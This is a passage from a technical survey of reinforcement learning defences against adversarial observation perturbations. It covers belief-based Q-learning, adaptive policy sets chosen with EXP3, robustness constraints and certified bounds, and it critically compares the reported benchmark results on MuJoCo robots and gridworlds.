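Finding this defence is NP-hard, even if an approximate answer is enough and both sides use memoryless policies. Anticipating the attacker is only part of the difficulty, because an agent that knows the attacker's fixed rule still has to solve a POMDP, which is itself NP-hard.

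The problem becomes much easier if the attacker can change states, actions or rewards but not observations. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the agent can work backwards from the last step. In each state, it calculates how the attacker would respond to each action, then picks the action with the best result. This takes polynomial time because the agent always knows which state it is in, so its choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others, as it would if observations could be false.

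McMahan and colleagues also tested a defence on a 10-by-10 grid with lava, where the attacker could interfere only in two corner regions. Without an attack, the best route earned 3, but an attack on observations in those regions reduced this to −100. The defended agent still earned 3 by going between the two regions, which kept it away from places where its observations might be false. It could not do this if the attacker could act everywhere.

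### Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, gave up on the exact solution and combined a set of possible states with the single-decision maximin rule. The set starts as the neighbourhood of the first observation, $M_0 = N(o_0)$. After each action $a_t$ and new observation $o_{t+1}$ it becomes

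$$M_{t+1} = \{\, s' : T(s' \mid s, a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in M_t \,\} \cap N(o_{t+1}).$$

The part in braces contains every state that the agent could have reached, and the intersection removes those that the new observation rules out. The agent then takes the action whose lowest value over this set is highest:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \min_{s \in M_t} Q(s,a).$$

CARRL used the same rule over the full neighbourhood, with action values from a world without attacks. Sun and Zheng also use the rule in training. At each step, the program finds the false observation that would lead the agent to the worst action, and the agent acts on that observation. The program then updates the action value, assuming that the next observation will be false too. At the junction where CARRL wrongly took the main road, the agent trained this way values that road at 5.4 instead of 7.2, so it takes the side road,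 which it values at 6.75.

As in other training against an adversary that responds to the policy, the action values may never settle. Sun and Zheng still proved a limit on how far the action values under attack can eventually fall below the best ones without an attack:

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot 2\varepsilon\gamma\left(l_r + l_p\,|S|\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $l_r$ and $l_p$ are the fastest rates at which rewards and transition probabilities change with the state, and $|S|$ is the number of states. The budget is doubled because the true state and the worst state the agent considers possible can lie on opposite sides of the observation. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the first factor is 19,900, while no return exceeds 100. Even if the transitions were the same in every state, the limit would be informative only if a shift of size $\varepsilon$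 changed the reward by less than about 0.25% of its maximum. The theorem also covers only the version without history.

Computing the exact set is impractical for continuous states, so Sun and Zheng trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, to output several guesses of the true state. They used these guesses as the set, although the guesses are not guaranteed to include the true state. They tested the resulting agent, BP-DQN, for ten episodes per attack on a continuous grid with gold to reach and a bomb to avoid.

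| Agent | True observations | PGD, 0.5 | PA-AD, 0.1 | PA-AD, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 157 | −53 | −11 | −36 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | −100 | −98 | −68 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −63 | −100 | −63 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 172 | 177 |

BP-DQN's score did not drop under these attacks. Its lead was much smaller under MinBest, an attack that makes the agent's best action look less attractive. There it scored 114 and plain DQN scored 98, both with standard deviations above 100. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN did worse than plain DQN even with true observations, so they were weak baselines for this task.

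An ablation under PGD with a budget of 0.5 shows that BP-DQN needs both of its parts. The combination scored 176, while maximin over random states from the neighbourhood scored −71 and an ordinary agent acting on one predicted state scored 46.

In their Atari tests, Sun and Zheng used a diffusion model instead of history. They trained this model, a type of network that removes noise from images, to turn each altered frame into one the game could have produced. Under PA-AD with a budget of 15/255, their agent scored 19.3 in Pong, where SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN lost almost every point. Denoising alone, without the maximin rule, scored 18.8. The defence works because pixel noise produces images that never occur in play, and it would not detect an attack that moved the ball to another plausible position.

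### What the history contributes

In 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues compared tracking with a memoryless version on a continuous grid. The tracking agent used the known rules of movement to compute a box that always contained the true state. The memoryless agent took the worst case over the full neighbourhood. Against an attacker that searched for the most damaging observation, the tracking agent scored 2.0, an ordinary undefended agent −20.8, and the memoryless agent −26.0. With true observations, the scores were 3.7, 4.1 and −0.6, so the memoryless agent did worse than the undefended one in both settings.

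The box can also protect an agent that is already trained. Venkatesh and colleagues added it to an ordinary cartpole agent without changing the network, and the agent kept its full score of 500 under random noise and under a random search for harmful observations. Without the box, the same network scored 291 and 300. With the box, each decision took about 34 times as long, but still only about a millisecond. The method needs accurate equations of motion, and it failed on cartpole when it used a learned belief instead.

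Venkatesh and colleagues found that an attacker could exploit the agent's belief, a question Sun and Zheng had left open. On a 5-by-5 grid where every step gives a reward of −1 and episodes last at most 1,000 steps, attackers reduced the agent's average return to −159 when they saw only the true state, and to −435 when they also saw the agent's set of possible states.

The agent did even worse with true observations, with an average return of −687. It had on average 3.6 candidate cells when its observations were true and 2.5 under attack. With more candidate cells, some of them next to the bomb, it wandered until time ran out in 70% of the episodes without an attack. In just over half of 500 training runs, the agent did worse with true observations than against any attacker tested. A budget of one cell is large on such a small map, which probably explains why the loss was so much smaller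 on the continuous grid. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the worst-case rule only when the set is large or the best two actions have similar values.

### PROTECTED: a set of policies instead of one

Sun and Zheng suspected no fixed policy could be best against every kind of attack, and suggested adapting to the attack the agent meets. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, do this with PROTECTED, which trains several policies and chooses among them after deployment. They argue that real attackers are often weaker than the worst case, because an attacker must first get past protected sensors and may lack the computing power to find the best attack.

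Their goal is low regret over $T$ episodes. If the agent uses policy $\pi^t$ against adversary $\nu^t$ in episode $t$, the regret is

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ J(\pi \circ \nu^t) - J(\pi^t \circ \nu^t) \right],$$

the shortfall compared with the best single policy in hindsight. Unlike the regret in the RAD methods, it compares different policies under the same attacks.

No method can efficiently keep this regret low if the comparison includes every possible policy. Suppose the adversary shows the agent the same meaningless view at every step, and only one sequence of 20 choices between two actions earns a reward. The agent can find that sequence only by trial and error among about a million possibilities. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict the comparison to a small set of policies and try to choose the set well.

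A set of policies dominates a policy $\pi$ if some random mixture of its members earns at least as much as $\pi$ against every adversary. A policy is non-dominated if the other policies in the set do not dominate it. In the driver's problem with equally common road states, "always medium" dominates "always slow" and "always stop" because it earns 7 against any adversary, while "always slow" earns 6 and "always stop" earns 1. The ordinary policy is non-dominated because it is the best when the views are true. Medium on "far" with slow on "near" and "always medium" are also non-dominated, because the first is the best when the adversary disguises half of all close cars and the second is the best when the views are random.

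Training adds one policy at a time. Given policies $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^k$, the ideal next one is the policy that can beat every mixture $\omega$ of them by the largest margin against some adversary:

$$\pi^{k+1} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\omega} \max_{\nu} \left( J(\pi \circ \nu) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \omega}\left[J(\pi' \circ \nu)\right] \right).$$

If the driver starts with the ordinary policy, the next addition is its reverse, slow on "far" and fast on "near". Against an adversary that swaps the views, the reversed policy earns 8 and the ordinary one 3. In practice, the program repeats three steps:

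1. It finds which existing policy does best against the current adversary.
2. It adjusts the adversary to increase the new policy's lead over that one.
3. It trains the new policy with PPO against the adjusted adversary.

The adversary here looks for situations that the existing policies handle badly but a new policy could handle well, instead of simply minimising the agent's return.

Liu and colleagues proved that, for any tolerance, a finite number of ideal additions brings the set's best member within that tolerance of the best possible policy against every adversary. They also constructed a task with two states, two actions and $H$ steps, where any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies falls short by at least 0.25. Returns in that task can reach $H$, so this shortfall is minor in a long episode. On the robots, three policies were enough to beat the earlier defences, and the main tests used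 five.

### Choosing among the policies with EXP3

After deployment, the agent chooses between policies using EXP3, an algorithm for repeated choices where the agent learns only the reward of the option it took. All policies start with equal probability.

1. The agent draws one policy at random and follows it for a whole episode.
2. It divides the total reward by the probability of having drawn that policy, and adds the result to the policy's running score.
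3. It sets each policy's new probability in proportion to $e^{\eta \times \text{score}}$, where $\eta$ controls the speed of adaptation.

The division corrects for some policies running more often than others. A policy chosen with probability 0.2 runs in about one episode out of five, so each of its rewards counts five times.

With $K$ policies, $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the expected regret per episode relative to the best policy in the set is at most $2H\sqrt{K \ln K / T}$. For five policies and 800 episodes, this bound is 20% of the largest possible return, and reducing it to 5% would take about 12,900 episodes. After ten episodes, the bound exceeds the largest possible return. In the tests, the agents found the best policy within 800 episodes, much faster than this worst-case bound guarantees.

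Liu and colleagues reported each method's score against the strongest of 108 learned adversaries. Under PA-AD attacks, PROTECTED scored 5,803 on Walker2d and 4,312 on Ant, while WocaR scored 2,722 and 3,164. PROTECTED's leads on Hopper and HalfCheetah were small. On Ant, PROTECTED also had a higher average reward than the earlier defences when the attacks switched on and off.

The ability to adapt explains only part of these gains. When Liu and colleagues used EXP3 to choose among three earlier agents (ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR), the combination scored 3,158 on Walker2d and 3,246 on Ant under PA-AD. Most of the improvement on those robots therefore came from the new policies. On HalfCheetah, the combination scored 4,328 and PROTECTED scored 4,411 with a standard deviation of 718, so the difference was negligible.

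### A3B against PROTECTED

Belaire and colleagues compared A3B with PROTECTED at three levels of adaptation. The scores under PA-AD were as follows.

| Agent | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3B | 4,931 | 2,580 | 3,205 | 4,478 |
| PROTECTED, no adaptation | 4,480 | 2,210 | 3,103 | 2,331 |
| PROTECTED, ten episodes | 5,520 | 3,221 | 4,186 | 4,522 |
| PROTECTED, full adaptation | 5,803 | 2,896 | 4,312 | 4,411 |

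A3B beats PROTECTED on all four robots when PROTECTED cannot adapt. With ten episodes of adaptation, PROTECTED wins on all four, although its lead on HalfCheetah is tiny. With full adaptation, it wins on every robot except HalfCheetah, where the difference of 67 is well within the variation between episodes.

Belaire and colleagues nevertheless write that their methods beat PROTECTED, with or without adaptation, in every case except Ant. This claim would be wrong for the PA-AD results, but it appears in their discussion of myopic attacks, where it is closer to the truth. A3B beat the fully adapted agent in six of the eight tests with MAD and PGD, and lost under MAD on Ant (4,071 to 4,440) and Walker2d (5,025 to 5,148).

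The fully adapted scores under PA-AD match those of Liu and colleagues exactly, including the standard deviations, so they were probably copied from that paper. That would explain why ten episodes of adaptation appear to work better than full adaptation on Hopper and HalfCheetah. It would also mean that the fully adapted agents faced the strongest of 108 adversaries, each trained for at least 5 million steps, while A3B faced adversaries trained for 500 episodes. The table may therefore understate PROTECTED's advantage.

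The unadapted agent is also a weak example of its method. EXP3 starts with equal probabilities, so without adaptation it picks a policy at random. A designer whose agent could not adapt after deployment would test the policies beforehand and install the one with the best worst-case return.

When Belaire and colleagues raised MAD's budget from 0.15 to 0.3, A3B lost 22% of its score on HalfCheetah and 14% on Hopper, while PROTECTED with ten episodes of adaptation lost 47% and 22%. However, PROTECTED's starting score on HalfCheetah, 4,551, matches the unadapted agent's score in the paper's main results. The ten-episode agent scored 5,296 under the same attack elsewhere in the paper, so the test may have compared A3B with a PROTECTED agent that did not adapt.

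Belaire and colleagues also removed the memory from PROTECTED's policies and concluded that the history of observations is essential to PROTECTED. With true observations, these memoryless policies scored only 2,451 on Hopper and 3,509 on Walker2d. But Liu and colleagues had used memory only on Ant and HalfCheetah, and their memoryless policies scored 3,652 on Hopper and 6,319 on Walker2d. Something other than the missing memory therefore probably caused the low scores.

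### Learning from repeated failures

Belaire and colleagues object that adapting between episodes is impractical for self-driving cars, because a car cannot be allowed to crash several times before it finds the right policy. This objection is strong where one failure is catastrophic, but weaker for systems that run many times and survive their failures, such as a sorting robot that drops a parcel. Vehicles in a fleet could also share what they learn, and late braking or a wide turn can reveal a poor policy without a crash. The ten-episode results suggest that useful adaptation may not take long.

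Even then, the agent needs a trustworthy measure of its reward after each episode. The simulations provide one, since the adversary changes only observations. A deployed robot may have to calculate its reward from the sensors that the attacker controls, so a successful attack could also make a bad policy look good. This could happen if the robot estimates distance travelled from a falsified position. A reward based on dropped parcels counted by hand would avoid this problem.

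Belief-enriched Q-learning avoids this objection because it uses its history within a single episode and can respond before anything has gone wrong. The objection still applies to EXP3, even after many successful episodes, because low regret describes only average performance. Suppose an adversary leaves the driver alone for 799 journeys and swaps the views on the last one. By then the driver has good reason to use the ordinary policy, and so drives fast into any close car that looks far away. The ordinary policy is still the best single choice over all 800 journeys, so a driver who used it throughout has no regret.

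## Setting a limit on the loss: robustness as a constraint

Most of the objectives so far subtract a weighted penalty from ordinary return, and their designers found the weight by trial and error. They had little else to go on, because a weight of 0.2 on a divergence or a regret does not correspond to any particular amount of lost return. A designer may find it easier to name the largest acceptable loss, such as a fifth of the nominal return. Andam and colleagues rewrote robust training in this form in 2026. If $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy that results from $\pi$ under its worst adversary, the main version of their problem is

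$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \Delta.$$

When both road states are equally common and the limit is 2, the driver chooses medium on "far" and slow on "near", for a nominal return of 7.5. A limit of 5 permits the ordinary policy. With a limit below 2, the only good policy left that fixes one action per view is to always choose medium.

A limit on the gap can still give rare states too little weight, and a stricter limit may be more dangerous. Suppose the road is clear 95% of the time. Driving fast on "far" and at medium speed on "near" has a nominal return of 9.75 and a gap of 1.2, or 12%. Always driving fast returns 9.5 and has no gap. If the designer tolerates a 20% loss, the driver slows to medium when a car looks close, but if the designer tolerates only 10%, the best permitted policy is to drive fast even when a car is close.

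### One inequality behind three penalties

The worst-case return is too expensive to compute at every training step, so Andam and colleagues limit an upper bound on the gap instead. They derived one bound for each of SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR from the same 2017 inequality by Achiam and colleagues, which contains a function $f$ that the user may choose freely. With $\delta_f(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s')] - f(s)$, it gives

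$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi^{\text{wc}}(a \mid s)\big)\,\delta_f(s,a)\Big] + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_f}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}[D(s)],$$

where $\epsilon_f$ is the largest absolute average of $\delta_f$ in any state under the attacked policy's actions.

The first term compares the two policies' actions in states the agent visits without an attack. The second accounts for the attacked agent reaching different states. This second term depends on the total variation distance $D(s)$ for any $f$, so the SA-PPO penalty appears in all three bounds.

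Setting $f = 0$ gives the SA-PPO bound with its corrected constant. Setting $f = V^{\pi}$ turns $\delta_f$ into the advantage $A^{\pi}$, whose average under $\pi$ is zero, and the bound on the return gap becomes

$$\text{gap}(\pi) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi^{\text{wc}}(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi}(s,a)\Big] + \frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_s[D(s)].$$

$\mathbb{E}_s$ averages over the states that the agent visits without an attack, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. The first term is RADIAL's loss. For a single decision, $\gamma$ is zero, so the second term vanishes and the bound is exact. In the earlier example, the driver's average advantage fell from zero to −0.85 under the worst probabilities, so the loss is 0.85. The attack moved 0.3 of the probability, so with rewards of up to 10, the SA-PPO bound would be 2 × 10 × 0.3 = 6.

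For WocaR, Andam and colleagues set $f$ to minus the worst-case value. Let $A^{\pi}_{\text{wc}}(s,a)$ be the amount by which the worst-case value of taking action $a$ exceeds the worst-case value of the state. Then

$$\text{gap}(\pi) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi}_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\Big] + \frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_s[D(s)].$$

By a standard identity, the first term of this bound equals the negative of the return gap, and the second is twice the SA-PPO bound. The inequality therefore reduces to the SA-PPO bound and gives no reason to expect WocaR's term to narrow the gap.

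A further theorem in the same paper justifies WocaR better. It concerns the change in worst-case return, written $J_{\text{wc}}$, when training replaces the current policy $\pi_k$ with $\pi$:

$$J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) - J_{\text{wc}}(\pi_k) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi_k}_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\Big] - \frac{2B}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D(s) + \gamma D_k(s)\right].$$

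The averages now cover the states that $\pi_k$ visits, $B$ is the largest absolute value of $A^{\pi_k}_{\text{wc}}$, and $D_k(s)$ is the total variation distance between the new policy and the current one. Choosing actions with high worst-case values raises this lower limit, while the divergence penalty reduces it because the attacked agent may not take the actions that the policy chose.

### A weight that changes during training

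To enforce the limit, Andam and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts along with the policy. With $C(\pi)$ for the upper bound on the gap, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,[C(\pi) - \Delta].$$

After each policy update, the program replaces $\lambda$ with $\max(0,\, \lambda + \zeta\,[C(\pi) - \Delta])$, where $\zeta$ is a small step size. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the bound $C(\pi)$ exceeds the limit $\Delta$ and falls toward zero while the bound is below it. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed gives the older penalty methods.

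Suppose the driver's limit is 1 and the program uses the exact gap. At weights above 1/4, the driver always drives at medium speed, which has no gap, so the weight falls. Below 1/4, the driver switches to slow on "near", which has a gap of 2, so the weight rises. The weight ends up hovering around 1/4. A driver who can randomise meets the limit exactly by choosing slow and medium equally often on "near", for a nominal return of 7.25.

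A multiplier may fail when the adversary that most reduces the return differs from the one that does most to break the constraint, because a weighted sum of return and constraint has only one worst adversary. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) describes this problem for an adversary that takes actions in the world instead of altering observations. Andam and colleagues avoid it by maximising nominal return, so that only their constraint involves an adversary.

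They call their methods RaC, for "robustness as a constraint":

- RaC-SA keeps the SA-PPO bound below the limit.
- RaC-Radial does the same with the RADIAL bound.
- RaC-Mono requires the worst-case return not to fall from one update to the next, and checks this with the lower limit above.

For RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, the limit is $\Delta = \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$. The tolerance $\eta$ is the acceptable loss as a fraction of the current nominal return.

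### Why the limit is not a guarantee

The bounds are so loose that the program can rarely satisfy them. The SA-PPO bound has a constant of 20,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a tolerance of 20% requires an average divergence below 0.1%. For a robot, a false observation may then shift the mean action by only about 0.2% of the standard deviation of the action noise.

RaC-Mono has a similar problem. Leaving the policy unchanged meets its real requirement, but the lower limit is then at most zero and usually negative, so the program records a violation.

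Andam and colleagues also made several changes to get the methods to train well:

- They dropped the terms for the distance between successive policies and relied on PPO's clipping to keep updates small. By their own estimate of the resulting error, with rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an average change of 1% per update could let the gap exceed the RaC-SA limit by 400, twice the largest possible gap.
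- They took the largest reward and advantage from the latest batch of experience instead of from all possible states and actions.
- They rescaled the gradient of the constraint to the same length as the gradient of the return, so that the large constants would not overwhelm learning. For RaC-SA, this cancels the constant from the policy update altogether and leaves it to affect only the speed at which $\lambda$ changes.
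- They capped $\lambda$ at a value between 0.05 and 1. Once the weight reaches its cap, the program can do no more to enforce the limit.

If the bound stays above the limit throughout training, $\lambda$ climbs to its cap and stays there. RaC-SA is then close to SA-PPO with a penalty that starts small and grows to a preset size. Andam and colleagues do not report how the multiplier changed during training, so it is unclear how often this happened. They also searched over four caps and four step sizes for the multiplier, compared with four penalty weights for SA-PPO, so the constraint did not remove the need for tuning.

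RaC-Radial may also differ less from RaC-SA than one would expect from its name. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for any actual false observation, the advantage term in its bound is at most about 1% of the maximum allowed by the divergence term, so its constraint mostly limits changes of action.

### The test with 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues tested eight methods on three robots. For each method and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers, using 776 combinations of settings with three random seeds each: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust SARSA. One set of 2,328 attackers took about 1,380 processor-hours, while training an agent took two to three hours. The table gives the score with true observations, followed by the lowest score under the three kinds of attack.

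| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with SA penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR alone | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
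| WocaR with SA penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

The clearest result is that the SA penalty raised the attacked scores of RADIAL and WocaR on every robot under every kind of attack. The case for constraints is weaker. A RaC method had the highest worst score on each robot, but not always the same one. RaC-SA greatly improved on the SA penalty on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but on Hopper it scored slightly lower under attack and more than a third lower with true observations. RaC-Radial scored lower than RADIAL with the SA penalty on HalfCheetah, and RaC-Mono scored far lower than WocaR with the SA penalty on Walker2d.

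These scores look better than a typical agent's worst case because of how the agents were selected and how the scores were averaged. Andam and colleagues trained agents with many settings, discarded those that did badly in a preliminary attack, and reported the one that did best in the full test. Their averages are interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes, so a robot that fell over in one attacked episode out of five could still have a high score. Some scores also vary widely between episodes, such as RaC-Radial's on Walker2d, which have standard deviations between 1,333 and 2,002.

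The training schedules differed too. The older methods raised the perturbation budget gradually from zero, while the RaC methods used the full budget from the start and let the multiplier rise. Part of the improvement may come from the change in schedule rather than the constraint.

### Whether the tolerance controls the loss

Andam and colleagues tried tolerances of 10%, 20% and 50%, and measured the scores under Robust SARSA.

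| Agent and robot | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA, HalfCheetah | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| RaC-SA, Hopper | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| RaC-SA, Walker2d | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| RaC-Radial, HalfCheetah | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| RaC-Radial, Hopper | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| RaC-Radial, Walker2d | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

A tolerance of 10% was worse than 20% for both methods on Hopper, and far worse for RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah. This may be because a strict limit stops the robot from learning to run well, which also lowers its score under attack. Andam and colleagues recommend 20% as the most consistent choice.

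The matching Robust SARSA scores show which tolerance each agent in the main table used, so readers can compare each agent's tolerance with its actual loss.

| Agent and robot | Tolerance | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA, HalfCheetah | 50% | 4% |
| RaC-SA, Hopper | 20% | 53% |
| RaC-SA, Walker2d | 10% | 33% |
| RaC-Radial, HalfCheetah | 20% | 37% |
| RaC-Radial, Hopper | 20% | 43% |
| RaC-Radial, Walker2d | 10% | 17% |

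Five of the six agents lost more than their tolerance, even though the tests left out the worst quarter of episodes. The comparison is not exact, because the constraint applies to discounted return and the scores are undiscounted totals. Still, in these tests, a designer who set the tolerance $\eta$ to 20% could not expect the robot to lose at most 20% of its score, and would have to tune $\eta$ like any other setting.

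### The same defences in different hands

The scores given for the older methods differ greatly from those in earlier papers. The WocaR agent of Liang and colleagues is best compared with WocaR with the SA penalty, because their method already included a weighted version of that penalty. The score of −89 comes from a reduced version of that method. The next table compares the lowest scores under attack in the two papers.

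| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, Liang and colleagues | 2,512 | 856 | 1,042 |
| SA penalty, Andam and colleagues | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL, Liang and colleagues | 2,674 | 1,439 | 1,395 |
| RADIAL, Andam and colleagues | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| WocaR, Liang and colleagues | 4,269 | 2,390 | 2,722 |
| WocaR with SA penalty, Andam and colleagues | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |

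Testing against more attackers should lower the scores, but several are higher in the later paper. Andam and colleagues used budgets they describe as standard (0.15 on HalfCheetah, 0.075 on Hopper and 0.05 on Walker2d), so the budget probably explains little of the difference. The agents also differ, as do the rules for choosing and averaging them. On Hopper, Liang and colleagues' WocaR scored well above every agent in the later test, but it was not tested against the 2,328 attackers.

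Chen and colleagues trained their own agents for HalfCheetah and attacked them with a budget of 0.15. The attack reduced SA-PPO's discounted return from 349 to 340 and WocaR's from 331 to 301. The two methods ranked in the opposite order in Liang and colleagues' tests. Such differences between implementations are as large as many of the improvements that papers report for new methods.

The constraint paper did not test RAD or ACoE, so the 2,328-attacker test provides no evidence about them.

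### How much error a tolerated loss allows

Instead of training for a given budget, a designer can start with a finished policy and a tolerated loss, then calculate how much observation error the policy can withstand. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, do this for a POMDP with known observation probabilities $P_0(o \mid s)$. They look for

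$$\delta^* = \max \delta \quad \text{such that} \quad V(P_0) - V(P') \le \Delta \;\text{ whenever }\; |P'(o \mid s) - P_0(o \mid s)| \le \delta \text{ for all } o, s,$$

where $V(P)$ is the policy's value under observation probabilities $P$. In their full model, the probabilities may also depend on the last action. Here $\delta$ limits the change in an observation's probability, whereas $\varepsilon$ limited the size of a false reading. An adversary may not introduce observations that were impossible before.

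Suppose the driver's camera shows the correct view 90% of the time. The ordinary policy then earns 7.5, and each additional 10 percentage points of error lowers its return by 0.5. With a tolerated loss of 1, $\delta^*$ is 0.2. A policy that chooses medium speed when the camera shows "far" and slow when it shows "near" earns 7.3 and loses only 0.2 for each additional 10 points, so $\delta^*$ rises to 0.5. For a single decision like this, the loss is $\delta$ times the return gap.

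Kraske and colleagues distinguish a "sticky" adversary, which picks one set of false probabilities and keeps it, like a sensor with a permanent fault, from a "non-sticky" one, which can change the probabilities depending on what the agent has observed and done. In their example, a rover measures the size and texture of sand before entering a corridor. Large, smooth sand and small, angular sand are safe, but other combinations trap the rover. When the sand is large and angular, an adversary gains from a false reading of "smooth" if the size reading was correct, but from a true reading of "angular" if the size reading was wrong. Only a non-sticky adversary can do both. For a 10% loss, $\delta^*$ was 0.101 against the non-sticky adversary and 0.108 against the sticky one.

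Enlarging $\delta$ can only make the worst case worse, so a binary search finds the limit. The program tests $\delta = 0.5$, keeps the lower or upper half of the range depending on the result, and repeats. About 24 tests locate $\delta^*$ to within one ten-millionth. Each test computes the worst-case value for one $\delta$. For policies with a fixed number of memory states, Kraske and colleagues proved that a non-sticky adversary gains nothing by remembering more than the policy does, and that computing this value then takes polynomial time. The sticky problem is NP-hard because one false probability must apply in every memory state.

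The results differ greatly between tasks. In the Tiger problem, where an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, a tolerated loss of 25% allowed the probabilities to change by only 0.015. In RockSample, where a rover decides which rocks to collect, the same tolerated loss allowed a change of 0.71, and no change in the probabilities could cause a loss of more than 35%. The non-sticky program handled a model with 1.5 million states in about half an hour, but the sticky one ran out of memory on two small versions of Tiger. Both programs need a complete model with a finite number of states, so neither can be used on the MuJoCo robots.

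### Different budgets for different sensors

Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to robots with continuous observations. Let $r_i(s)$ be the budget for component $i$ in state $s$. They look for the largest budgets, on average, that keep the loss in discounted return below a tolerance $\beta$:

$$\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\sum_i r_i(s)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\nu \text{ within } r}\left[J(\pi) - J(\pi \circ \nu)\right] \le \beta.$$

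The exact loss depends on where the attacked robot would go, which is unknown. Chen and colleagues use the states that the robot visits without an attack, add a KL penalty with weight $\alpha$ for changes of action, and approximate the effect of small errors with a quadratic formula. The solution, as long as no budget reaches its lower or upper limit, is

$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}.$$

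Here $g_i(s)$ measures how quickly a small error in component $i$ changes the expected advantage, $M_i(s)$ measures how strongly larger errors add to this effect, and $\kappa$ is a constant that rises with the tolerance. The formula gives small budgets to components whose errors quickly reduce the return.

The paper also bounds how far the loss can exceed the tolerance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and no advantage above 1, this bound is about 2.5 million, while the robots' discounted returns are a few hundred, so the evidence has to come from tests. Chen and colleagues tried four policies and four tolerances on each of three robots. The largest loss under four attacks stayed within the tolerance in 77% of these 48 settings and was at most 1.25 times the tolerance in 85%. Some losses were much larger, such as SA-PPO's loss of 128 on Walker2d with a tolerance of 40.

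The KL penalty was essential. For plain PPO on HalfCheetah with a tolerance of 20, the loss was 17 with the penalty and 285 without it.

A policy can stay within a tolerance on discounted return and still fail late in an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its value. On Hopper, SA-PPO's largest loss of discounted return was 31, within the tolerance of 40, but PA-AD cut SA-PPO's total episode score from 3,203 to 1,198. A designer who cares about whole episodes would need to limit the undiscounted loss.

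### Certified lower bounds on the attacked return

A certificate can turn a tolerated loss into a guarantee. CARRL certified single decisions, but other methods certify the return of a whole episode by adding random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, an adversary who shifts an observation by $\delta$ only moves the centre of the noise. The total variation distance between the noisy observations with and without the shift is

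$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For a shift of $\sigma/2$, the distance is about 0.20. If an agent's return always lies between 0 and 200 and averages 190 without an attack, changing one observation by this amount cannot reduce the average below about 150, however the policy reacts.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend such certificates to designers who dislike variable returns. With $G$ for an episode's return and $k > 0$ for the strength of risk aversion, they calculate

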